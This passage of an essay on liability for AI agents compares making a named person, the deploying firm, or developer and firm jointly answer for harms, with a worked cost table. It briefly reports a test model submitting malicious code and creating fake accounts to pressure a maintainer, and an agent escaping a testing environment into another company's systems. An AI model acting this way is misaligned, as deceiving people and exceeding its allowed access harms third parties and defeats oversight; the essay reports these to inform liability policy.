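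Nippon Life's licensing claim is also awkward because, as Kalish notes, it relies on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although another law specifically bans corporations from practising law. As of 9 October 2026, the judge had not ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

### When nobody reads each action

Lawyers can answer for a brief because they can read it before they sign, but nobody can review every action of a busy agent before approving it. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing one day's actions takes 83 hours. If one of those actions is dangerous and the reviewer checks a random sample of 100, the sample has a 1% chance of including it.

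A signature on that agent's daily log would be worth very little, and would put the signatory in Elish's moral crumple zone.

A person can still answer for the limits on what the agent may do. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 actions delete data, spend money or contact outsiders. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on each before allowing it and finish in under three and a half hours. Someone would have to decide which actions need approval, and that decision is small enough for one person to understand and sign.

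The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, faced this problem in July 2026. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

The institute and Anthropic answered for the incident by investigating and explaining it. The institute's paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reported that no harm had resulted. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That phrase describes the model, but people had decided how to set up the test, and a named person could have approved those decisions beforehand. With no reported loss, a court would have had little to compensate, even if somebody had been careless.

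A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, more directly raises the question of who pays. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without a direct human instruction. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* asks whether the developer, the deployer or both should be responsible for such an attack. OpenAI was both in this case, but the answer will be harder when a small business runs an agent that another company developed.

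### Three ways to divide liability

One option is to make a named person responsible for each agent. That person then has a reason to set limits and watch for problems, much like the safety lead in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. But this fails as a way to compensate victims, because a manager earning $80,000 a year cannot pay for a $2 million loss caused by an agent. A firm could also name a junior employee who has no power to switch the agent off.

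Strict liability for the deploying organisation compensates victims more reliably. The victim need not find out who wrote a prompt or approved a permission, and the organisation can buy insurance. The cost may discourage small firms from using agents that would do more good than harm. Strict liability for the deploying organisation also gives the developer little reason to fix a fault, unless customers can recognise a safer model and will pay more for it.

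Shared liability gives both the developer and the firm using its AI agent a reason to reduce losses, but the strength of that reason depends on each one's share. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent and each causes $20,000 of losses a year to other people. The developer could halve those losses by spending $1 million a year on a safer model. Each firm could then spend $1,500 on tighter permissions to cut its remaining losses by a quarter.

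| Who bears the losses | Safer model? | Tighter permissions? | Losses | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | No | No | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| Deploying firms | No | Yes | $15 million | $1.5 million | $16.5 million |
| Developer | Yes | No | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| Developer 50%, firms 50% | Yes | No | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |
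| Developer 25%, firms 75% | Yes | Yes | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |

The even split fails because, once the developer has improved the model, tighter permissions prevent only $2,500 of losses per firm. A firm that bears half of those losses saves $1,250, less than the $1,500 cost of tightening permissions. A firm that bears 75% saves $1,875, which is more than the cost.

These figures are invented, but they show why one company may not take a cheap precaution when the other bears all the liability. A court could not calculate the ideal shares so neatly, and the example leaves out the possibility that developers and customers could bargain their way to the same result.

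Dividing the loss can also leave a victim having to claim against several companies. Joint liability lets the victim recover the full loss from one company, which then claims a share from the others. The EU directive imposes joint liability on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but not on a firm that only uses the product. A firm that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service can count as a manufacturer.

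The three designs can work together. The deploying organisation could compensate the victim and recover part of the money from the developer. A named person would answer to the organisation for setting and enforcing the agent's limits, and would face discipline for neglecting this duty but would not have to pay for the whole loss.

### What professional discipline can teach

Several lessons from the lawyers' cases apply to agents. Judges did not let lawyers blame ChatGPT, and AB 316 bars a similar excuse in civil claims. Lawyers who repeated an error after a warning fared much worse than those who corrected it, and a firm that leaves an agent's permissions unchanged after a near miss should expect to fare worse too. Judge Kang's requirement to keep prompt records also suits agents. A log of who granted each permission would show whether a junior had chosen it or inherited it from a manager.

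Other features of professional discipline have no close equivalent when an agent does the work. A lawyer signs a finished document, but an agent keeps acting after its last approval. Most software engineers and managers, unlike lawyers, have no licence that regulators can suspend. Someone harmed by an agent may not know which company was running it, let alone which employee, whereas a court knows which lawyer appeared before it.

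Fines and damages also follow different principles. A judge can fine an inexperienced lawyer less, or accept an apology instead. The victim's loss is the same whether a trainee or a partner caused it, so if the law reduces what the trainee owes, someone else has to bear the rest. An employer can usually do so more easily than the person who was harmed.
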